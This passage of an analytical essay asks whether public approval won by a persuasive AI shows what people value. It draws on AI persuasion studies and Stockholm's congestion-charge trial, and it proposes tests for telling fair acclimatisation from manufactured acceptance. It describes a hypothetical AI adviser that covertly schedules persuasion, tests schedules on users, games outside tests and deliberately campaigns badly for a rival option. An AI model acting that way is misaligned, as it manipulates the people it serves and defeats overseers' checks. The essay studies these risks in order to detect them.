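A chatbot can also steer people's choices when they have no strong view. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an eBook to receive, using either a search engine or a conversational AI. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, without telling participants. They found that persuasion by the AI nearly tripled the rate at which people picked sponsored books. Because those books were chosen at random, they were on average no better than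 the rest, so the extra picks are not evidence of what readers value. This is a clear example of a proposer creating demand, though most people care far less about which free book they get than about the memory of a death.

Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* covers a wider population. According to Mindful AI's newsletter *Google Just Proved AI Can Change Your Mind Without You Knowing*, the study had 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, some of whom made decisions involving real money. The newsletter presents the study as proof that AI can change people's minds without their noticing. Even if that is true of a single encounter, it doesn't establish whether the change lasts or builds up.

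In an experiment on covert persuasion outside the laboratory, researchers ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their opinions. They stopped after an ethical backlash. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed how the accounts presented their identities and claimed authority in comments that the forum's moderators later released. It did not examine how many people changed their minds. The backlash helps explain why nobody has tried anything like the adviser's secret schedule on real patients.

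### Whether warnings help

Most of the evidence suggests that people can't, or don't, discount an AI's influence once they know about it, so publishing the adviser's schedule may not protect them. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* reports on an experiment in which about 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with the help of an AI that favoured one side. Their views moved towards that side, and telling them about the bias, either before or afterwards, made no difference. Interactive suggestions also moved people more than the same suggestions shown as fixed text.

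Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes a study of 1,601 Americans in which arguments written by AI moved support for various policies by nearly 10 percentage points. The effect was about the same whether the arguments were credited to an AI, credited to a human expert, or not labeled, although more than nine in ten of those who saw a label believed it.

This second result is less worrying than it sounds. A good argument for importing cheaper drugs is just as good if a machine wrote it, so a reader who ignores the label may be reasoning well. A warning of bias, however, gives the reader reason to suspect that the AI has left something out. People who ignore such a warning are either making a mistake or don't know how much to correct for it. A woman who knows that the adviser's stories favor one side still doesn't know what it left out, such as the story of the sister who is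 the only one to remember the funeral.

Some warnings partly work. In an American experiment with 2,144 people, a strong warning about chatbots' possible biases reduced the persuasive effect of a short ChatGPT conversation by 28 per cent. *Whale You Go Green?* (2026) cites research in which people seldom spotted manipulative turns in a conversation, but complied less if a warning appeared at the right moment. A notice beside each of the adviser's stories might therefore do more than a plan that patients read once, three years earlier. Someone other than the adviser would have to write the notice, because the adviser could choose wording that people soon learned to skip.

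Even a 28 per cent reduction leaves nearly three-quarters of the effect in place. Warnings of this kind might weaken a campaign, but the approval that followed would still not be good evidence of what people value.

### The dispute over real-world effects

Karthik Tadepalli and Felix Simon both accept the laboratory results but doubt that they matter much outside the laboratory. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI could change minds on a large scale, the American midterm elections of 2026 should have shown it. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of this, yet they lost heavily, and the polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. Only 1.7 per cent of the voters replied, and 10 to 20 per cent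 of those who replied kept talking for an hour or more, which is 2 or 3 of every thousand voters contacted. Tadepalli adds that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on the subject gained a real audience.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, both attribute the gap between experiments and real campaigns to attention. People in an experiment have agreed to read what the AI writes, whereas a voter can delete the message. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that most experiments on AI persuasion force people to encounter the message. Simon thinks reaching people is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, once a campaign has paid to reach people, AI costs $48 to $75 for each voter it persuades, compared with $100 for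 traditional methods. That saving would be useful but wouldn't transform campaigning.

However, the election results are weak evidence, because Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements, and seeing an advertisement made with AI is different from talking to an AI. The low reply rate is much stronger evidence, but it measures how people respond to unwanted texts from strangers. Millions of people already consult the memory adviser about their health, so it has their attention before it mentions memory editing. Tadepalli also sets aside the case of an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations, because he is interested in direct persuasion, but engineered habituation depends on that kind of control.

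Kalla's trial is better evidence for the sceptics, because its users chose to talk to the chatbot and kept doing so for eight weeks. Kalla concludes, much as Tadepalli does, that chatbots cannot make people sit through open persuasion, so survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies. Anyone who thinks an AI adviser could reshape public opinion has to explain why it would succeed when this chatbot had almost no effect.

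### From a persuasive chatbot to a patient planner

The best explanation is that Kalla's chatbot waited for the subject to arise and argued about an economic policy on which people already had a view. The adviser instead introduces an option that most people have never considered, begins with the version they are most likely to accept, and ends by changing the default. None of these trials tested a system that plans a long schedule to win acceptance for a new moral option, so they don't prove that such a schedule would fail or provide direct evidence that it would work.

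Much depends on whether the effects of separate conversations add up. In the election experiments, about half of the persuasive effect remained after a month in Britain, and about a third in the United States. The table assumes that an open conversation about memory editing moves people by 0.36, as Kalla's did, that half of any accumulated effect survives each month, and that each new conversation works as well as the first. It shows the level that the total effect would approach just after each conversation, and how many people in 100 would then approve if 20 did at the start.

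| Conversations | Total shift in standard deviations | Approvals in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One only | 0.36 | 32 |
| One a month | 0.72 | 45 |
| One a week | 2.26 | 92 |

The last row is almost certainly too high. A tenth conversation on the same subject is unlikely to persuade as well as the first, since the AI runs out of new facts and the listener may lose patience. If a third of the effect lasted from each month to the next, monthly conversations would lead to only 38 approvals. But the table shows why a small or moderate effect in one sitting is a poor guide to the effect over three years, and why a trial of repeated, open conversations would be more useful than another trial of a single one.

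More capable systems may be better at planning how to win people over, as well as more persuasive in each conversation. Simon reports that, in experiments by the UK's AI Security Institute and others, training a model specifically to persuade and packing its answers with facts each increased its persuasiveness more than making it bigger did. The advantage of supplying information faster must eventually stop growing, because people can only read so much. Better planning has no such obvious limit. A more capable adviser could choose which patients to approach first, notice when a story had begun to bore people, and propose a new version of memory editing once the last one seemed normal.

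Such an adviser could also run its own experiments. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations is far too small for any patient to notice, but by the usual statistical standards a researcher could detect it reliably with about 13,600 people in each of two groups. A service with several million users could compare a hundred different schedules at once and keep the best, without needing to understand why it worked. No one knows how much this would add, since even the best schedule may have only a weak effect.

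### Whether people yield more easily on AI than on politics

In the longer trials, people seemed to change their views about using AI more readily than their views on an economic policy. Eight weeks of hidden argument barely changed their views on the policy, while days or weeks of conversation changed whom they wanted to confide in and what they thought it acceptable to tell a machine. If this pattern holds, an AI developer should be especially suspicious of approval for giving AI systems a larger role, because ordinary use of the product would produce some of that approval.

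The results do not establish this, and the method of influence seems to matter at least as much as the subject. Assuming a bell curve, the change in Shi and colleagues' personal group, minus the small change in the impersonal group, is about 0.35 standard deviations. That is ten times the effect of Kalla's hidden arguments, but almost the same as the effect of the one open conversation about economic policy. Shi and colleagues' own analysis, which adjusts for starting preferences, suggests a somewhat larger effect, though the uneven groups make both figures uncertain.

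People in these trials were also trying out what they later judged. Someone who talks to an AI about her divorce has some experience of what the survey asks about, but hearing an argument about a new tax doesn't give anyone experience of living under it. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a like-for-like comparison. For instance, one chatbot could argue for wider use of AI advisers with half of its users and for an equally unfamiliar policy with the other half, over the same number of weeks. If both halves changed their views equally, the experience of using the AI probably caused the change in the earlier trials. Memory editing would then be more like the tax than the chatbot, because Marta can't try it by talking to an AI.

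## How to tell fair acclimatization from manufactured acceptance

In 2006, Stockholm introduced a congestion charge for a few months and then asked residents whether they wanted to keep it. Drivers paid each time they crossed the edge of the inner city on a weekday. The city openly got the public used to the charge, and researchers measured opinion before, during and after the trial.

### Stockholm's seven-month trial

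The public had not asked for the trial. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014), the city's Social Democratic mayor promised before the 2002 election to introduce no road tolls during the next term. The Green Party then demanded a full-scale trial in return for supporting a Social Democratic national government, and got it. The official who ran the project later said that local Social Democrats had privately thought it "the most expensive way ever devised to commit political suicide". Opponents pushed for a referendum, which they expected to win, and politicians scheduled it for September 2006, after the trial.

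The trial had several safeguards that the memory adviser's schedule lacks. The city announced it in advance, with an end date. Its planners set a target of cutting car traffic across the boundary by 10 to 15 per cent, and an evaluation programme produced almost 30 reports on topics from emissions to taxis. The charges stopped about seven weeks before the vote, so voters were deciding whether to bring them back. Traffic had fallen by about 20 per cent, and 53 per cent voted to keep the charges.

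Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compares six surveys that asked people how they would vote. The figures leave out the undecided.

| Survey | Would vote yes |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 43% |
| 2005, just before the trial | 34% |
| April 2006, during the trial | 53% |
| December 2007, after the charges returned | 65% |
| 2010 | 67% |
| 2011 | 68% |

The surveys covered slightly different areas, but Eliasson checked this and found that it made a negligible difference.

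Voters would very probably have rejected the charges in a 2005 referendum, so holding the trial first largely settled the result. Holding it first is easy to defend if the trial changed people's minds by teaching them something.

### What changed people's minds

The obvious explanation is that people saw the charges working. Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues (2009) took this view in *The Stockholm congestion-charging trial 2006*, calling the visible improvement in travel times pivotal to the change in attitudes. Similarly, Streetsblog Massachusetts' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026) credits first-hand benefits for New York City voters' support for their new toll, which they backed by 42 to 35 per cent in a poll, though it cites no earlier poll of the city alone for comparison.

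Eliasson's later analysis casts doubt on this explanation for Stockholm. Beliefs about what the charges achieved changed little and by 2010 had fallen back to about their 2004 level, but support stayed high. Even among people who thought the charges had no effect on congestion, support more than tripled from its lowest point. Support among drivers who often paid rose from 15 to 53 per cent.

Many residents also forgot that they had changed their minds. In 2006, 29 per cent of respondents planned to vote yes and said they had become more positive that year. In the 2007 survey, only 13 per cent remembered becoming more positive during that same period, although the share planning to vote yes had risen by 19 percentage points.

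Gothenburg introduced similar charges in January 2013. Support in surveys rose from 33 per cent in November 2012 to 50 per cent in November 2013, again excluding the undecided (Hess and Börjesson, 2017, *Understanding attitudes towards congestion pricing*). *Scandinavian Toll Cordons' Effects* (Franklin, Eliasson and colleagues, 2016) estimates how much of the change in attitudes each possible cause explained.

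| Possible cause | Share of the change |
|---|---|
| Benefits were larger than people expected | None |
| Harms were smaller than people expected | Up to 9% |
| Public transport improved at about the same time | About 2% |
| Related attitudes changed, such as those to taxes | About 11% |
| Status quo bias | More than two-thirds |

Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, also attribute the change in Gothenburg mainly to status quo bias. But they did not measure that bias directly. They used the term for whatever the other causes left unexplained, so it could include things the survey missed, such as people discovering that the charges didn't disrupt their daily routines. The two surveys also questioned different people, so they could not track how any individual's opinion changed. Still, support rose by similar amounts among people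 who paid a lot and people who paid little, which is hard to explain if each person was learning how the charges affected them.

If the researchers are right, the same bias also inflated opposition before the charges began. In that case, the 34 per cent support in 2005 is no better a measure of what Stockholmers valued than the 68 per cent support in 2011.

People could still reject the charges after getting used to them. In September 2014, after 20 months of paying, 55 per cent of Gothenburg's voters chose abolition. *The Swedish Congestion Charges* (Börjesson and Kristoffersson, 2017) reports that a poll just afterwards found 51 per cent in favour of the charges, possibly differing from the vote because the 22 per cent who were undecided in the poll had leaned towards no. The charges stayed, and in 2015 the peak charge rose by 22 per cent to raise more money, much of it for a railway tunnel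 that was losing public support. By March 2016 support for the charges had fallen again.

Franklin and colleagues ask whether a government may introduce a policy that people would vote against beforehand but for afterwards, if status quo bias alone explains the change in their votes. They are tempted to say yes when the policy uses resources better and raises welfare, but they call this far from obvious. Their tentative answer applies the fourth view of acceptance to roads.

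### Seven tests of a schedule

An outsider could test an AI's schedule in at least seven ways, most of which have some counterpart in Stockholm.

| Test | What it requires | What its defenders care about |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | People know the schedule and its aim before it starts | Control over the process |
| Pace and exit | People can slow the schedule or leave it | Control over the process |
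| Rivals and critics | People hear as much about the alternatives and objections | Informed reflection |
| Outside scheduler | Someone other than the proposer sets the steps | The no-AI baseline |
| Fixed standards | Someone writes down beforehand what will count as success | The merits of the proposal |
| Break and fresh vote | Exposure stops for a while before people vote again | Informed reflection |
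| Different orders | People reach the same verdict whichever order they hear things in | Informed reflection |

A capable proposer could pass every one of them without deserving to.

Disclosure is probably the easiest test to pass, since telling people about a default did little to weaken its effect in experiments. The Stockholm case suggests that people may also misremember their earlier opinions. A patient who reads the plan in the first year may be certain by the third that she always approved of memory editing. Outsiders would therefore have to record people's opinions at the start and later show them their old answers.

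The freedom to leave protects those who use it, but it can also make approval look higher than it is. Suppose 100 people start the adviser's schedule, 20 of them already in favour of memory editing, and 60 of the objectors leave after the first story. Of the 40 who remain, 20 approve, so approval has risen from 20 to 50 per cent without anyone changing their mind. The final survey therefore has to include the people who left. The adviser could also discourage people from leaving, by asking whether they want to continue just after its most moving story, or by withdrawing its advice on everything else if they stop. People may also lose the wish to stop while they are still free to, like Gandhi with his pills.

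Equal time for alternatives should help, because liking seems to depend on how often people encounter an option relative to its alternatives. But an adviser that chooses the alternatives can still skew the comparison. If it presents dulling one memory alongside a plan to delete every memory of the dead, dulling looks moderate. It could also give critics half the time but invite only boring ones, so the critics should choose their own speakers and material.

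Even then, the balance can shift once a schedule starts. Eliasson reports that 39 per cent of newspaper articles about Stockholm's charges were negative before the trial and 3 per cent were positive. After it began, 22 per cent were negative and 42 per cent positive. Newspapers may have led public opinion, followed it, or just reported emptier roads.

If a health ministry set the schedule, the adviser would no longer choose the steps, but it would still choose the proposals. Suppose one in ten unwanted practices gains acceptance under the ministry's schedule. An adviser that submits twenty can expect two to succeed, and it can then say that the public came to value both under an independent process. The ministry would have to publish the failures too, and it would need staff who had not learned about memory editing from the adviser.

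Fixing the standards beforehand stops a proposer from claiming success on whatever went well. It helps much less if the proposer already knows what will go well. A standard transport model predicted that Stockholm's charges would cut traffic by 16 per cent during the hours they applied, and the actual cut was 20 per cent. Anyone with forecasts that good could suggest only targets that the policy was sure to meet. If the adviser knows that memory editing improves sleep but weakens family ties, it will suggest measuring sleep rather than family ties.

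The meaning of a standard can also change over time. Eliasson suggests that Stockholmers may have gradually changed what they meant by "some benefits" and "large benefits", so the same answer might not have expressed the same opinion in 2004 and 2011.

Stockholm is a partial example of a break followed by a fresh vote. Support was 53 per cent in April, while the charges were in force, and 53 per cent in the referendum, when nobody had paid them for weeks. That is some evidence that support did not depend on daily exposure. But the break was short, and people about to vote on the charges were almost certainly still hearing about them.

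A proposer could pass this test if its influence lasted through the break, because people can keep an attitude they don't endorse. It could also pass by making people dependent, since people who miss an option during a break may vote to have it back. Kirk and colleagues found that people grew attached to an AI within weeks. Memory editing may not allow a real break, because a patient whose memory is gone cannot have it back for three months to see how she feels.

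Testing whether people reach the same verdict regardless of the order in which they hear the stories requires separate groups, because nobody can hear two different stories first. Comparing the groups' totals may hide the effect on individuals. Suppose half of all people side with whichever story they hear first, and the other half react against it. Approval will be 50 per cent in both groups, although every person's verdict depended on the order. The adviser can pass this test even more easily if it picks the orders itself, or if its influence is strong enough to win approval from any starting point.

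A proposer that knows all the tests in advance can prepare for them together. Outsiders could make this harder by choosing the critics and the date of the fresh vote only after the schedule has begun. They could also compare groups instead of relying on a single public.

### A four-group experiment

In a hypothetical experiment, researchers recruit people who have never heard of memory editing and randomly assign them to four groups. Some try a drug that dulls one painful memory for a week and then wears off.

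| Group | Preparation | Approval | Gain over the previous group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 20% | – |
| 2 | The facts alone | 35% | 15 points |
| 3 | The facts and first-hand experience, arranged by an independent party | 45% | 10 points |
| 4 | The same facts and amount of experience, on the AI's own schedule | 60% | 15 points |

The facts account for 15 points of the total rise, experience for 10 and the AI's arrangement for the remaining 15. The split between facts and experience depends on which the researchers add first. Had they added experience first, it might have raised approval by 20 points and the facts by only 5.

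The 15-point gap between the last two groups could be chance if the groups are small. The margin of error on that gap is about 14 points with 100 people in each group, but about 4 with 1,000. The same gap in a large experiment would establish that the AI influenced people, since both groups had the same facts and the same amount of experience.

It would not show that the AI manipulated them. The AI may have put the same facts in an order that people found easier to understand. The independent party also had to choose an order and may have chosen badly, perhaps by opening with the sister who alone remembers the funeral. If another independent party got 55 per cent approval, the AI's lead would shrink to 5 points. On the main theories, manipulation also depends on things that approval figures don't measure, such as whether the AI hid its plan and why it chose that order.

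Researchers could learn more by testing how well each group understands the facts, then measuring approval again after six months without contact. If the fourth group understands no more than the third, and its approval falls back to 45 per cent, the extra approval probably came from familiarity or from the mood in which people answered. If the fourth group understands more and its approval stays at 60 per cent, the AI may simply have taught people well.

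People holding the four views would use the same figures differently. Someone who relies on the no-AI baseline would set it at 20 per cent if nobody else would have told the public about memory editing, but perhaps at 45 if a health ministry would have run its own programme. Someone concerned with control would exclude the last 15 points unless people had known about the AI's schedule and been able to stop it. On the reflective view, all 60 per cent could count if those people still approved after learning how the AI had arranged things. A defender of the fourth view would pay little attention to these figures and ask how the patients were doing.

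An experiment of this kind does not cover the cases where defaults and norms matter most. Researchers can give one woman a drug for a week, but they cannot make memory editing normal in society for her alone. They would have to compare whole cities. Eliasson does something similar when he compares Stockholm with Helsinki and Lyon, where people thought about congestion charges much as Stockholmers had before the trial. He concludes that the main difference was that Stockholmers had lived with the charges. But cities differ in many ways, and nobody assigned the charges at random.

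### When the exposure is simulated

In value extrapolation, an AI could simulate all four groups without recruiting anyone. Evidence from Stockholm gives some reason to think that an outside model can be more accurate about people's behaviour than they are. Residents' accounts of how they had changed their driving implied a fall in traffic of 5 to 10 per cent, but private car trips across the boundary fell by about 30 per cent. The transport model's forecast for all traffic was much closer to what happened.

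But accurate predictions of approval would not be enough. An AI that could predict opinion perfectly in 2005 would have forecast 68 per cent support in 2011 if Stockholm introduced the charges, and probably continued majority opposition if it did not. An AI that simulates only the world in which its proposal has gone ahead will tend to find that people accept the proposal.

The proposer should therefore not choose which experiences to simulate. One alternative is to let supporters of memory editing choose 100 sequences and opponents another 100, then draw 100 more at random from a list both sides agreed on beforehand. But the overall approval rate would mostly reflect how many sequences each side was allowed to submit. Suppose the simulated Marta approves after 95 of the supporters' sequences, 20 of the opponents' and 55 of the random ones, which is 170 out of 300, or 57 per cent. If the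 supporters had supplied 300 sequences with the same approval rate, the total would have been 72 per cent.

When verdicts differ this much, the AI should report the three results separately and not claim that Marta approves. CEV's rule here is to keep the options open. Clinics could offer the temporary drug to patients who ask for it, make nothing the default, and put off any permanent procedure until more people have tried the drug. If Marta had approved after 95, 90 and 93 of the sequences, her verdict would be much better evidence, provided the simulation was accurate. Researchers could check this by having the simulation predict the results of the four-group experiment before they ran it. Even a simulation that passed might be wrong about three years of daily conversation, because no experiment has lasted that long.

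### Approval that the proposer could have won for either side

All the tests are ways of asking how easily the proposer could have won approval for something people did not value. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows why this matters:

odds after seeing approval = odds before × (chance of approval if people's values favour the option ÷ chance of approval if they do not)

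If the adviser's schedule wins approval 90 per cent of the time either way, the fraction is 1 and approval changes nothing, as in the original memory-editing case, where it counts neither for nor against memory editing.

In the table, the chance of approval is fixed at 90 per cent when people's values favour the option, and varies when they do not.

| Chance of approval if values do not favour the option | Confidence after approval, starting from 50% | Confidence after approval, starting from 20% |
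|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 60% | 27% |
| 30% | 75% | 43% |
| 10% | 90% | 69% |

A persuasive proposer's failure can be more informative than its success. With the figures in the second row, approval raises an observer's confidence from 50 to 60 per cent, but failure to win approval lowers it to 20. The same reasoning applies to congestion charges. Hess and Börjesson note that support for them has risen after introduction in virtually every city that has tried them, from Singapore to Milan. A rise in support is therefore weak evidence for any particular city's charges. Gothenburg's vote to abolish its charges deserves more attention, because people had had 20 months to get used to them.

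Nobody knows the figures in the left-hand column for a real AI. Researchers could estimate them by having the AI campaign for the opposite option, such as a ban on memory editing, with a separate group. Suppose the AI succeeds 90 per cent of the time when it campaigns for the option people's values favour and 30 per cent of the time when it campaigns for the other, and that neither campaign's result affects the other's.

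- If editing wins approval and the ban does not, the chance of that result is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 when people's values favour editing, and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 when they favour the ban. The evidence for editing is 21 to 1.
- If both campaigns win approval, the chance is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 either way, so the observer learns nothing about people's values.

Under these assumptions, the second result is uninformative whatever the two success rates are, because an AI that can bring one group to love memory editing and another to demand a ban has shown only that it is skilled at changing people's attitudes.

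The adviser could cheat here too, by campaigning badly for the ban, so a rival system with the same resources and a reason to win should run that campaign. Running it on the real public would also mean deliberately persuading thousands of people of something the researchers may think false. A small group of volunteers who know they may hear either side would be better, as would simulated people if the simulation has proved reliable.
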